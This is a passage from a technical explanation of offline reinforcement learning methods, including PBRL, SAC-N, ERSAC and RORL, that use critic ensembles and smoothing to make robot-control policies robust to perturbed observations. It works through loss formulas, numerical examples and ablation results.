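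$$y_k=r+\gamma\big[\bar{Q}_k(s',a')-\beta_{\text{in}}\,U(s',a')\big]$$

Each critic uses its own estimate at the next state, but they all subtract the same penalty. Bai and colleagues found that this alone did not control the values of unsupported actions. So at each recorded state PBRL also draws ten actions $\tilde{a}$ from the current policy. Nobody knows what reward or next state these actions would have led to, and PBRL makes up a target from the critic's present value:

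$$y_k^{\text{ood}}=\max\big\{0,\;Q_k(s,\tilde{a})-\beta_{\text{ood}}\,U(s,\tilde{a})\big\}$$

Suppose three critics assign such an action values of 90, 100 and 110. Their standard deviation is about 8.2, so with $\beta_{\text{ood}}=0.2$ the targets are roughly 88.4, 98.4 and 108.4. If all three values were 100, the targets would also be 100 and training would not change the action's value. CQL's penalty, by contrast, doesn't depend on the critics' uncertainty.

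The critics' estimates are poor early in training, so $\beta_{\text{ood}}$ starts at 5 and decays towards 0.2. The made-up target never settles by itself, because it keeps lowering positive values for as long as the critics disagree. The ordinary Bellman loss on recorded steps has to counteract this through the network's shared parameters.

Bai and colleagues show that, in a simple table of states and actions, the critics' disagreement about a state-action pair is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$, where $n$ counts how often the pair appears in the data and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Quadrupling a large count therefore about halves the disagreement. For neural networks, their evidence is experimental. They tried several other ways of controlling the values of unsupported actions, including penalties on large network weights, but only training on sampled actions worked acceptably.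 Setting the target to zero for every sampled action made the critics too pessimistic.

PBRL averages 74.4 on the 15 datasets left after excluding the full-replay ones, which contain the complete record of a training run. CQL averages 67.4 in the same experiments. These averages are not comparable with those for SAC-N and EDAC, because Bai and colleagues trained for one million steps and An and colleagues for three million. PBRL's scores on hopper-medium varied widely across five runs, with a mean of 75.3 and a standard deviation of 31.2. Adding a fixed random network to each critic, which keeps the critics more diverse, raised the mean to 81.6 and halved the standard deviation.

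### When a shared target produces optimism

These methods assume that disagreement between critics is a fair measure of uncertainty. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argue that the shared target in SAC-N and many related methods can undermine this assumption. They compare shared and independent targets for evaluating a fixed policy. With shared targets, every critic trains towards the mean of the ensemble's next-step values minus their standard deviation. With independent targets, each critic trains only on its own next-step value, and the method subtracts the standard deviation after training.

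Independent and shared targets differ in when the spread across critics is computed. Errors at one recorded state-action pair affect the values at others, through both the Bellman target and the network's generalisation. Some of these effects are negative, since raising the value at one point can lower it at another. With independent targets, each critic's errors combine across points before the algorithm computes their spread. With shared targets, the algorithm computes the spread at every point first and then combines the spreads, using the same positive and negative weights.

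Suppose the value at some state-action pair depends on the errors at two points with weights 1 and −0.5, and the errors are uncorrelated with standard deviations 1 and 4. Independent targets give a penalty of $\sqrt{1^2+(0.5\times 4)^2}\approx 2.2$, while shared targets give $1\times 1-0.5\times 4=-1$. Subtracting a negative penalty raises the value, so the estimate meant to be pessimistic is higher than the estimate with no penalty.

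Ghasemipour and colleagues derive this for infinitely wide networks, where training can be described exactly. To show that it also happens outside that setting, they simulated 1,000 small datasets with linear critics. They discarded the runs in which the values might diverge, and 221 of the remaining runs produced an optimistic bonus.

SAC-N does very well on the three running robots, so on that evidence the theorem does not discredit it. The theorem applies to a fixed policy and a penalty of one standard deviation, whereas SAC-N takes the minimum of its critics' estimates and keeps changing its policy. The theorem shows that shared targets can turn pessimism into optimism, but not how often this happens in practice.

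There is some evidence that keeping the critics independent matters on harder tasks. Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, MSG, trains fully separate critics on independent targets and has the policy maximise their mean minus their standard deviation. They report that it matches earlier methods on the easier benchmarks and beats them by a wide margin on the antmaze tasks, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. They also tried substitutes for separate networks that need less computation and work well in ordinary supervised learning. These performed comparably on the simple tasks but failed on the difficult ones.

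PBRL combines the two schemes, because each critic keeps its own next-step value but subtracts a penalty shared by all the critics. The theorem doesn't cover this combination.

### Uncertainty sets in place of the minimum

In their preprint *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) criticize SAC-N for a different reason. They object that it takes the minimum separately for each action, which ignores how the critics' errors are correlated across actions. Suppose one critic values two actions at 10 and 2, and another values them at 2 and 10. SAC-N assigns each action a value of 2, so a policy that chooses between them with equal probability also gets 2, even though each critic alone would give that policy an average of 6.

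Their method, ERSAC, replaces the minimum with a set of plausible value vectors for each state, each holding one value per action, and evaluates the policy against the worst vector in the set. If the set is a box that spans each action's lowest and highest values, ERSAC reduces to SAC-N. If it is the convex hull, meaning all weighted averages of the critics' vectors, the random policy in the example gets 6. The hull and the box give the same answer for a policy that always takes the same action, so the hull helps only when the policy is somewhat random.

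The version they favour uses an ellipsoid fitted to the critics' vectors and sized to contain 90 per cent of them. The policy's value is then

$$\langle\pi,\mu\rangle-\Upsilon\,\big\|\Sigma^{1/2}\pi\big\|$$

where $\pi$ lists the policy's action probabilities, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the vectors, and $\Upsilon$ is the size of the ellipsoid. The second term is $\Upsilon$ times the standard deviation of the policy's expected value across the critics. This is again a confidence bound, but on the policy as a whole.

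ERSAC can also replace the ensemble with an Epinet, a single network that takes an extra random input and outputs a different plausible vector for each draw of that input. With a suitable design, the mean and covariance of these vectors can be computed directly, without sampling.

Chenreddy and Delage created datasets from cautious, neutral and risk-seeking behaviour, so that some actions were systematically rare. The scores below are averages over the three kinds of behaviour, and a score of 100 matches a reference policy. In CartPole the agent balances a pole, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft.

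| Task and number of recorded steps | SAC-N | Convex hull | Ellipsoid | Epinet ellipsoid, no sampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CartPole, 1,000 | 76 | 74 | 79 | 77 |
| CartPole, 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 | 69 | 74 | 97 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 | 98 | 100 | 104 | 106 |

The large gain comes on LunarLander with little data, and there is none on CartPole once data are plentiful. The Epinet version also trained faster, taking 0.10 seconds per epoch on LunarLander against 0.35 for SAC-N. It had a higher average than SAC-N on each of five Atari games, but its differences from CQL and IQL, another established method, were small relative to the variation across only three runs.

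These results are suggestive at best for the walking robots. ERSAC as published handles only a finite set of actions, not continuous torques, and the experiments omit EDAC, the obvious competitor. The "robust" in the title refers to uncertainty about values, and Chenreddy and Delage did not test any policy on perturbed observations.

### Neighbouring states

SAC-N, EDAC and PBRL all control how values vary with the action at recorded states. SAC-N takes the minimum over its critics at states $s$ and $s'$ from the dataset. EDAC diversifies the critics' action gradients, $\nabla_a Q_j$, but not their state gradients. PBRL samples new actions but keeps the recorded states. An's group and Bai and colleagues also varied only the actions when they checked the uncertainty estimates.

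None of the three methods directly limits how much the values or the policy change between neighbouring states. In the pillar example, ten critics may agree exactly on the value of steering left at $s$ and of steering right at $\hat{s}$. PBRL then has no disagreement to penalise at either state, and the minimum over the critics equals their mean. The car still hits the pillar when it misreads its state, even if EDAC makes the critics' gradients highly diverse at each state.

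Any disagreement among the critics at $\hat{s}$ would be a useful warning, but it affects training only if the algorithm evaluates the critics there. Bai and colleagues considered generating states as well as actions, and PBRL's theory assumes samples varied enough to cover both. They settled for actions because random states took more resources to generate and actions alone gave reasonable scores, though those scores came only from tests with exact state readings. Yang and colleagues later extended PBRL's penalty to perturbed states in RORL and measured how well SAC-10 and EDAC-10 withstand attack without that extension.

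## Smoothing the value function and the policy over nearby states

When Yang and colleagues tested CQL on walker2d-medium, the critic's values shifted between neighbouring states. Conservative smoothing is meant to reduce these shifts. The researchers sampled 2,560 recorded steps at each perturbation scale. They reduced each state's 17 coordinates to four with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and plotted the critic's values against one of the four. The curves for CQL separated as the scale grew. When they added their smoothing loss to CQL's training, the value function became smoother.

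These plots show only one of the compressed coordinates and use a moving average, so they illustrate the problem more than they measure it. The smoothed version of CQL was more robust under attack, which is firmer evidence.

After training, the robot runs only its policy, but the critic shapes that policy during training. The policy moves towards actions to which the critic assigns high values, so if those values jump between neighbouring states, the actions can jump too. RORL therefore penalises sharp changes between nearby states in both the critic and the policy.

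### Two penalties from online reinforcement learning

Both penalties build on SR²L, an online method that Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*. They mainly wanted to learn from less experience. Many physical systems change smoothly from state to state, so a good policy should usually act similarly in similar states, and penalizing abrupt changes in action between them narrows the search for a policy. The penalty also made policies more robust to measurement error.

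SR²L's penalty for a policy is

$$\mathcal{R}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}D_J\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)\Big]$$

and its penalty for a critic is

$$\mathcal{R}^{Q}=\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\big(Q(s,a)-Q(\hat{s},a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The policy's penalty contains the same maximisation as the action diff attack. Training finds the nearby state where the policy's output differs most from its output in the original state, then adjusts the network to reduce that difference. If the policy outputs a single action rather than a distribution, the squared distance between the two actions replaces the divergence between the two distributions. The critic's penalty compares the value of the same action in the two states.

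Shen and colleagues added the policy penalty to TRPO, which learns only from its current policy's experience. They also added each penalty separately to DDPG. To find $\hat{s}$, they took ten gradient steps and moved the state back into the set whenever it left. They trained ten policies per method and task. Smoothed TRPO earned a higher average reward than plain TRPO on Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant.

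Trained policies were then tested on Swimmer and HalfCheetah with observations perturbed either by random noise or by an adversary. In both cases the smoothed policies lost reward more slowly as the disturbance grew. However, the adversary maximised the same difference between actions that the policy penalty had reduced in training, using the same ten-step search. The adversarial test therefore favours the smoothed policies and does not show how they would fare against an attack that targets reward directly.

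Roboticists often call a policy smooth when it produces steady movements over time, which is a weaker property than smoothness over nearby states. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two. If $J$ is the matrix of the policy's sensitivities to each coordinate of the observation $o$, the action changes at the rate $\dot{a}=J\dot{o}$. With exact readings, $o$ changes only as the robot moves, so a policy can produce steady actions and still be very sensitive in directions along which the robot's motion never changes $o$. Noise also pushes $o$ in those directions, and an attacker can choose the worst of them. SR²L and RORL penalise sensitivity in every direction inside the box.

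SR²L is harder to justify offline. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) points out that smoothness penalties like this one depend on artificial states near the real ones. If smoothing overestimates such a state's value, offline training collects no new experience that could correct the error.

### An asymmetric penalty for the critic

RORL changes SR²L's critic penalty to allow for this. Let $\delta=Q(\hat{s},a)-Q(s,a)$ be the amount by which the value at the perturbed state exceeds the value at the recorded one. The smoothing loss for each critic is

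$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(s,a)=\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\Big[(1-\tau)\max(\delta,0)^2+\tau\min(\delta,0)^2\Big]$$

The loss weights the squared difference between the two values by $1-\tau$ if the perturbed state has the higher value and by $\tau$ if it has the lower value. Yang and colleagues use $\tau=0.2$, so an overestimate counts four times as much as an underestimate of the same size. They argue that underestimating an unfamiliar state does little harm in offline learning, whereas overestimating it can draw the policy towards it.

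Suppose $Q(s,a)=100$ and the search considers two neighbours, with values of 104 and 95.

| Value at the neighbour | $\delta$ | Loss at $\tau=0.2$ | Loss at $\tau=0.5$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 104 | 4 | 12.8 | 8 |
| 95 | −5 | 5 | 12.5 |

At $\tau=0.2$ the maximum selects the neighbour valued at 104, and training lowers that value towards 100. An underestimate would have to be more than twice as large as the largest overestimate to be selected instead. At $\tau=0.5$, which gives SR²L's symmetric penalty apart from a factor of one half, the maximum selects the neighbour valued at 95, and training raises that value. The weight therefore affects both which neighbour training corrects and how strongly.

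The action $a$ in this loss is always the recorded one. Yang and colleagues leave out the policy's own actions because, close to the data, they want the policy to stay near the recorded behaviour.

They tested several values of $\tau$ on walker2d-medium. Without attacks, $\tau=0$ performed poorly, and 0.5 and 1.0 did worse than dropping the critic's smoothing loss. Under four of the five attacks, 0.2 did slightly better than 0, 0.5 and 1.0. So on this task the asymmetry matters at least as much for performance without attacks as for robustness.

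Yang and colleagues attribute the failure at $\tau=0$ to overestimation of the recorded state-action pairs, even though that setting punishes only overestimates. This may happen because training can close the gap between 104 and 100 by raising the recorded value of 100 instead of lowering the 104, and at $\tau=0$ there is no penalty on underestimates to bring the recorded value back down.

The critic's smoothing loss also has a small weight in the total loss, $\beta_Q=0.0001$. The loss of 12.8 in the example adds only 0.00128, as much as a Bellman error of about 0.036 on a value of 100. The smoothing loss can gradually even out values that the recorded rewards leave undetermined, but it cannot outweigh a clear signal from those rewards.

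### The policy's penalty

The policy's loss keeps SR²L's symmetric form. Leaving out SAC's entropy bonus, the policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\Big[-\min_j Q_j(s,a)+\beta_P\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}D_J\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)\Big]$$

An asymmetric weight would make little sense here, because a difference between two action distributions has no optimistic or pessimistic side.

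The coefficient $\beta_P$ sets how much estimated value can be traded for consistency during policy training. In the benchmark runs, Yang and colleagues set it to 1 on Walker2d and to 0.1 on the other two robots. In the earlier example, a false reading moves the average torque from 0.5 to 0.1 and the divergence is 2. At $\beta_P=0.1$ the penalty is 0.2, so removing the difference lowers the loss only if it reduces estimated value by less than 0.2 points. A sharp change of action can therefore remain after training if the critics assign it a high enough value.

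A policy can also reduce this penalty without bringing its mean actions closer together. If its actions follow a normal distribution, doubling the standard deviation $\sigma$ cuts the penalty to a quarter. If the robot then carries out the mean action, the reduction that comes from increasing $\sigma$ gives no protection against a false reading.

### Finding the worst neighbour

Both losses contain a maximum over infinitely many states. RORL approximates each maximum by drawing $n$ states uniformly from the box, where $n$ is 10 or 20, computing the loss at each and keeping the largest. It chooses the worst state separately for each critic and for the policy.

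This search is even weaker than the attack with 50 samples. In the same linear example, the best of 20 samples achieves on average only about a quarter of the possible increase. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a version that searches with gradients. To limit computation, they used gradients with probability one half at each training step, but a thousand steps still took 72.7 seconds, compared with 29.6 for sampling alone. The two versions produced about equally robust policies. The gradient version was slightly better on halfcheetah-medium and slightly worse on walker2d-medium.

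During testing, by contrast, the same kind of search turns a mild attack into a severe one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the length of training may explain the difference. An attacker has to find a damaging reading at the current step, while training lasts three million steps and draws fresh samples at each one. A direction that 20 samples miss at one step may well be sampled later, and the penalty then acts on the same shared weights.

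Taking the largest loss among the samples also worked better than averaging the losses. It produced a more conservative policy under small perturbations and a more robust one under large perturbations, with the same amount of computation. Robustness on walker2d-medium rose with the number of samples, but even a single sample ($n=1$), which is random noise with no search, beat SAC-10 by a wide margin. The margin is less impressive than it sounds because SAC-10 often fails on this dataset even with exact readings, and RORL's separate penalty on the values of perturbed states was still active.

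### What each penalty contributes

Yang and colleagues retrained RORL on walker2d-medium without each smoothing loss in turn. These are the robust scores over attack scales from 0 to 0.3:

| Attack | Full RORL | No policy smoothing | No critic smoothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 94.1 | 92.8 | 92.7 |
| Action diff | 90.9 | 78.7 | 91.1 |
| Action diff, mixed-order | 56.9 | 48.6 | 57.3 |
| Min Q | 71.0 | 67.1 | 62.2 |
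| Min Q, mixed-order | 43.3 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| Average | 71.2 | 65.3 | 68.7 |

Policy smoothing matters most against action diff, where removing it lowers the score by 12.2 points with the sampling search. This is unsurprising, because the attack maximises the divergence that the smoothing loss minimises. Removing policy smoothing also lowers the score by about 4 points under both forms of min Q, an attack that the loss does not directly target. The benefit is especially large at perturbation scales above 0.2, although the loss used perturbations of only 0.07 in training.

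Critic smoothing makes no useful difference against the action diff attack. Removing it lowers the score under the min Q attack by 8.8 points with the sampling search and 3.1 points with the stronger search. The min Q results are harder to interpret because removing the smoothing loss also changes the critics that guide the attack, and rougher critics could make the damage look smaller than it is.

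The critic's smoothing loss is also the slowest of RORL's additions to compute, since all ten critics must evaluate every sampled state. Its average gain of 2.5 points, measured on one dataset with four training runs, is modest. Yang and colleagues report that the loss also stabilises training and improves the final score without attacks. Both smoothing losses matter less on this task than the added pessimism about perturbed states.

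### How S4RL's state augmentation differs

A cheaper way to use nearby states is to treat them as extra data. Sinha, Mandlekar and Garg (2021), in *S4RL*, alter the recorded states slightly and average the critic's values over the altered copies. With $k$ copies of the current and next states, the error that training reduces is

$$r+\gamma\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}Q(\tilde{s}'_i,a')-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}Q(\tilde{s}_i,a)$$

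The method uses two copies, and the policy trains on the original states. It assumes that each altered state is physically possible and has nearly the same reward as the original.

This formula controls the average value over the copies but doesn't directly limit the differences between them. If the critic assigns 104 and 95 to two copies and the target is 99.5, the error is zero although the values are 9 points apart. Smoothing happens indirectly, because training draws new copies each time and a network that fits similar targets at many nearby points tends to give those points similar values. S4RL also doesn't penalize differences between the policy's actions in neighbouring states, and it adds no pessimism about the altered states beyond what the underlying method already applies.

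Sinha and colleagues tested seven ways of altering the state in CQL on twelve D4RL datasets for the three running robots. Small Gaussian noise raised the average score from CQL's 49.96 to 60.57, and moving the state along the critic's gradient, a simple adversarial choice, raised it to 61.6. Setting a random coordinate to zero lowered the score to 45.31, and swapping two coordinates lowered it to 47.73, probably because both destroy information such as a joint's speed. They took the CQL baseline from Fu and colleagues' results instead of rerunning it, so some of the gain may come from differences in set-up.

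Performance depended heavily on the size of the alteration. On a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, CQL alone succeeded 77 per cent of the time. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 raised the success rate to 85 per cent, but the rate was 80 per cent at 0.001 and only 53 per cent at 0.01. If the noise moves a state too far, the appropriate action or the reward may differ, which makes the averaged target wrong.

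All these scores come from tests with unperturbed observations. Yang and colleagues tested robustness and found that adding S4RL to PBRL improved it slightly on walker2d-medium and had little effect on halfcheetah-medium. RORL was more robust on both, but it also differs from PBRL in its Bellman target, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of explicit smoothing.

More recent work uses the data to set how far a state can move. In *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (2026), one method limits the move by the distance to the state's neighbours in time, and interpolates the state, action, reward and next state together. A second method takes the limit from the most similar state anywhere in the dataset. The changes stay small where recorded states are close together, whereas RORL's box is the same size everywhere.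 Interpolating the rewards also avoids S4RL's assumption that the reward stays the same when the state changes.

### Where neighbouring states need different actions

A walking robot's dynamics change abruptly when a foot hits the ground, because the ground exerts force on the foot only during contact. Such environments lack the smoothness that Shen and colleagues use to motivate smoothing. *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems* (Banjanin and Burden, 2017) shows that the optimal policy and its value generally inherit this nonsmoothness from the dynamics, even when the cost is smooth.

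Their example is a simulated two-legged body whose leg forces depend on which feet touch the ground. In a landing manoeuvre, they compute the best leg forces for each initial tilt of the body. The best policy has a kink where the order in which the feet land changes. In a take-off manoeuvre, the outcome, the best torque and its value are all discontinuous at the corresponding point. A smooth network can only approximate that discontinuity with a steep slope, which a smoothing loss penalises.

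The breaks in the example occur only when both feet make or lose contact at the same instant, and such states usually form a vanishingly small part of the state space. Banjanin and Burden argue that the breaks still matter because they multiply as behaviour becomes more complex. If $n$ contacts happen almost together in each of $k$ strides, there can be up to $(n!)^k$ smooth pieces. Two feet and ten strides allow up to 1,024 pieces, and a regular gait with nearly simultaneous contacts passes close to many of the boundaries between them.

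RORL's perturbations are large enough that they can change whether a foot is touching the floor. If a knee angle has a standard deviation of 0.3 radians, the policy's training scale of 0.07 allows a perturbation of 0.021 radians, or 1.2 degrees. For a lower leg half a metre long, that moves the foot by about a centimetre.

Simulation makes the problem somewhat less severe. *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (2024) explains that a discrete-time simulator applies a contact force over a whole time step, which removes the instantaneous jump. Randomness in training also smooths the objective by averaging over many slightly different outcomes. Both effects help explain why reinforcement learning can handle contact at all. However, the right action can still differ between the two sides of a contact, and simulated benchmarks may understate the difficulty on a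 real robot.

In the pillar example, suppose −1 means steering left and +1 means steering right, with $\sigma=0.2$. Two states on opposite sides of the switch then have a divergence of 50. If $\beta_P=1$ and the critics' estimates are 100 points lower for a crash, keeping the sharp switch gives the policy a lower loss than driving straight into the pillar. If $\sigma$ is instead fixed at 0.1, the divergence is 200 and driving straight into the pillar gives the lower loss. Braking is the sensible response when the reading might be on the wrong side of the switch, but the penalty doesn't favour braking over any other action that is the same in both states.

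The amount of smoothing therefore has to be tuned. According to Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, researchers first tried to limit how steep a policy could be anywhere, then moved to local limits because the global ones left the policy too little flexibility. Kobayashi and Yamanaka add that the original implementation of local smoothing was cumbersome and smoothed too little. *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (2026), a recent offline method, blends a smoothed correction into its value targets and gets its best results with intermediate weights. It kept higher returns than CQL and two other methods as observation noise increased on three medium datasets, which supports moderate smoothing against noise but is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker.

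Falls create a similar difficulty for the critic. Suppose a leaning robot can still recover at a recorded state worth 100, while at a neighbouring state it has tipped too far and the true value is 20. The drop of 80 is real, but at $\tau=0.2$ it gives a smoothing loss of 1,280, far more than the overestimate of 4 in the earlier example. The maximum selects the fallen state, and training pushes its value up towards 100. The asymmetric weight makes this push 60 per cent weaker than at $\tau=0.5$, and the small $\beta_Q$ weakens it much further, but the value still moves in the wrong direction. The dataset may contain no falls from that point, so there may be no data to bring the value back down.

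## Pessimism about perturbed states and the complete RORL algorithm

The example of the leaning robot also shows how smoothing can spread high values beyond the data. The smoothing loss pulls the value of a neighbour just outside the recorded states up towards 100, and a network whose output is flat up to the edge of the data and slightly past it will often stay flat further out. The network can then also assign high values to states in which the robot is already falling.

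RORL's Bellman target and policy loss evaluate the critic only at recorded states, so these inflated values cause harm indirectly. The critic uses the same weights for every state, so raising the value of a perturbed state also tends to raise the values of untried actions at nearby recorded states. If the policy then picks one of those actions, the error enters the Bellman target and spreads to earlier steps.

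RORL therefore adds a second penalty, the OOD loss, which lowers the values of perturbed states where the critics disagree.

### Smoothing without the added pessimism

Yang and colleagues tested whether smoothing alone would be enough by adding it to existing methods. On walker2d-medium, they added both smoothing losses to EDAC but no OOD loss, relying on EDAC's gradient term for pessimism. This version was slightly more robust than plain EDAC at attack scales between 0.2 and 0.3, but performed significantly worse under attack overall. They conclude that smoothing without an explicit penalty on unsupported state-action pairs can make a strong offline method less robust.

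The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it used the symmetric setting $\tau=0.5$ instead of RORL's 0.2. On this dataset, RORL does worse at $\tau=0.5$ than with no critic smoothing, at least without attacks. The symmetric setting may also explain some of EDAC's decline.

IQL has no ensemble and learns its values from recorded actions. Smoothing made it slightly more robust on walker2d-medium and hopper-medium but hardly changed it on halfcheetah-medium. The smoothing settings came from RORL's own attack experiments, so they may not suit IQL. S4RL's altered states likewise did little for PBRL under attack, perhaps because PBRL penalises disagreement only at recorded states and so never directly lowers the values of altered ones.

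However, smoothing clearly made CQL more robust on walker2d-medium, even though CQL's penalty also covers only recorded states. Smoothing without the OOD loss can therefore help, but not reliably. Removing the OOD loss from RORL tests the effect of that loss more directly, because the rest of the method stays the same.

### A target below the current value

The OOD loss starts from a recorded state $s$. The algorithm samples a perturbed state $\hat{s}$ uniformly from the box around it and draws an action $\hat{a}$ from the policy at $\hat{s}$. It then computes $u(\hat{s},\hat{a})$, the standard deviation of the critics' values for that pair. Critic $i$ gets the target and the loss

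$$y_i^{\text{ood}}=Q_i(\hat{s},\hat{a})-\lambda\,u(\hat{s},\hat{a}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y_i^{\text{ood}}-Q_i(\hat{s},\hat{a})\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training treats the target as a fixed number, so the only way to reduce the loss is to lower $Q_i$. Apart from the perturbed state, this is essentially PBRL's penalty.

Suppose five critics value the pair at 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. Their mean is 100 and the squared deviations average 50, so $u=\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$. These are the resulting targets:

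| Critic's current value | Target at $\lambda=1$ | Target at $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 | 82.93 | 89.29 |
| 95 | 87.93 | 94.29 |
| 100 | 92.93 | 99.29 |
| 105 | 97.93 | 104.29 |
| 110 | 102.93 | 109.29 |

Every critic moves down by the same amount, so the disagreement itself stays as it was.

Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler target, the lowest of the critics' values. In the example, all five critics would train towards 90. The highest value would fall by 20, the lowest would stay the same, and the push would end once all five matched. This version has no $\lambda$ to tune, but its strength can be adjusted only by changing the number of critics. It did about as well on hopper-medium-expert. With ten critics, however, it significantly overestimated values on walker2d-random and underestimated them on hopper-medium and walker2d-medium.

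The critic's total loss weights the OOD loss by a coefficient $\beta_{\text{ood}}$. Since the target is always $\lambda u$ below the current value, the slope of the weighted loss with respect to $Q_i$ is $2\beta_{\text{ood}}\lambda u$, so $\beta_{\text{ood}}$ and $\lambda$ affect training only through their product.

### Why the weight decays

In most runs that use the OOD loss, $\lambda$ starts high and decreases during training. In the attack experiments on walker2d-medium, it decreases from 1 to 0.1 in steps of $10^{-6}$ per training step, so it reaches 0.1 after 900,000 of the 3 million training steps.

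As in PBRL, the penalty is strongest early in training, when the critics' estimates are poor. Yang and colleagues warn that keeping it that strong could make the whole value function negative. Bai and colleagues say that a small penalty weight needs a more accurate estimate of the uncertainty, which the critics can provide only later. In their tests, a decaying weight worked across more tasks than any constant one.

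### How the penalty and the smoothing fit together

At first sight the two critic penalties conflict, because smoothing ties the value at $\hat{s}$ to the value at $s$ while the OOD loss lowers it. They act on different actions, though:

| State and action | Loss | Effect on the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded $s$, recorded $a$ | Bellman loss | fits the reward plus the lowest estimate at the next state |
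| Perturbed $\hat{s}$, recorded $a$ | smoothing loss | keeps the value close to that of $(s,a)$ |
| Perturbed $\hat{s}$, policy's action $\hat{a}$ | OOD loss | lowers the value in proportion to disagreement |

If the recorded action is to brake gently, braking gently from a slightly different position should be worth about the same. If the policy would swerve from that position instead, and the critics disagree about the value of swerving, RORL lowers its value estimate for swerving.

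When the policy's action is close to the recorded one, the two penalties act on nearly the same values, and the OOD loss is much stronger. With the final settings for walker2d-medium under attack, $\beta_{\text{ood}}=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.1$, and the disagreement of 7.07 from the example, the OOD loss pushes the value down with a strength of $2\times0.5\times0.1\times7.07\approx0.71$. Once the perturbed state's value is $x$ points below the recorded one, smoothing pulls it back up with a strength of $2\beta_Q\tau x=0.00004x$, which would match the downward push only at a gap of nearly 18,000 points. A Bellman error of 0.35 on a recorded action produces a pull as strong as that push. So, as in PBRL, mainly the Bellman loss stops the values from sinking.

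Smoothing could also reduce $u$, the disagreement between critics on which the OOD loss depends. It pulls each critic's value at $(\hat{s},a)$ towards the same critic's value at $(s,a)$, and the critics largely agree about recorded pairs. Their values at $\hat{s}$ would then move closer together, even though the data would contain no more information about $\hat{s}$. The tiny weight on critic smoothing should keep this effect small.

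### One full training step

RORL extends SAC-10 and keeps its Bellman target, its network sizes and its learning rates. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, reuse the losses with small changes and set out the training loop, which updates the critics before the policy. In that order, one step of RORL goes as follows:

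1. Draw a batch of 256 recorded steps $(s,a,r,s')$.
2. Let the policy choose an action $a'$ in each $s'$, take the lowest value among the slow copies of the ten critics, and form the shared Bellman target $y$ from it, including SAC's entropy bonus.
3. Sample $n$ perturbed states around each $s$, at scale $\varepsilon_Q$. For every critic, keep the one with the largest smoothing loss for the recorded action.
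4. Sample $n$ perturbed states around each $s$, at scale $\varepsilon_{\text{ood}}$. Draw one action from the policy at each, compute the critics' standard deviation there and form the lowered targets.
5. Update every critic to reduce $\big(y-Q_i(s,a)\big)^2+\beta_Q\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}+\beta_{\text{ood}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}$.
6. Move the slow copies half a per cent of the way towards the updated critics.
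7. Sample $n$ perturbed states around each $s$, at scale $\varepsilon_P$, and keep the one where the policy's action distribution differs most from that at $s$. Update the policy to raise the lowest critic value at $s$ and to reduce that difference, again with the entropy bonus.
8. Lower $\lambda$ slightly if it has not yet reached its final value.

The smoothing losses use only the worst of the $n$ samples, while the OOD loss averages over all of them. With $n=20$, step 4 alone requires 5,120 perturbed states and 51,200 critic values, which the GPU computes in parallel.

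### Removing the OOD loss from RORL

Yang and colleagues retrained RORL on walker2d-medium without the OOD loss, and once more with $\varepsilon_{\text{ood}}=0$. The second version penalises the policy's actions only at recorded states, as PBRL does, but keeps both smoothing losses. These are the robust scores over attack scales from 0 to 0.3:

| Attack | Full RORL | Penalty at recorded states only | No OOD loss |
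|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 94.1 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Action diff | 90.9 | 70.5 | 62.0 |
| Action diff, mixed-order | 56.9 | 44.1 | 37.6 |
| Min Q | 71.0 | 46.3 | 35.9 |
| Min Q, mixed-order | 43.3 | 26.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 71.2 | 52.4 | 45.2 |

Removing the OOD loss lowers the score by 26 points on average, compared with 5.9 for removing policy smoothing and 2.5 for removing critic smoothing. Penalising disagreement at recorded states recovers 7.2 of the 26 points. Extending the penalty to perturbed states, which is what RORL adds to PBRL, recovers the other 18.8.

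Much of this gain comes from learning a better policy, which scores higher at every attack scale, rather than from robustness in the strict sense. With no attack, removing the OOD loss lowers the score almost to SAC-10's. Under random noise, which does little harm to these policies, the version without the loss scores 25.7 points less than full RORL. The OOD loss thus makes training on this dataset succeed.

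Dividing each version's score under an attack by its score under random noise roughly separates the two effects. Under the mixed-order min Q attack, full RORL keeps 46 per cent of its random-noise score, the version with $\varepsilon_{\text{ood}}=0$ keeps 36 per cent, and the version without the loss keeps 32 per cent. Under the mixed-order action diff attack, the shares are 60, 60 and 55 per cent. So the loss also helps policies keep their return, but mostly against an attack guided by the critics, and the critics differ between versions.

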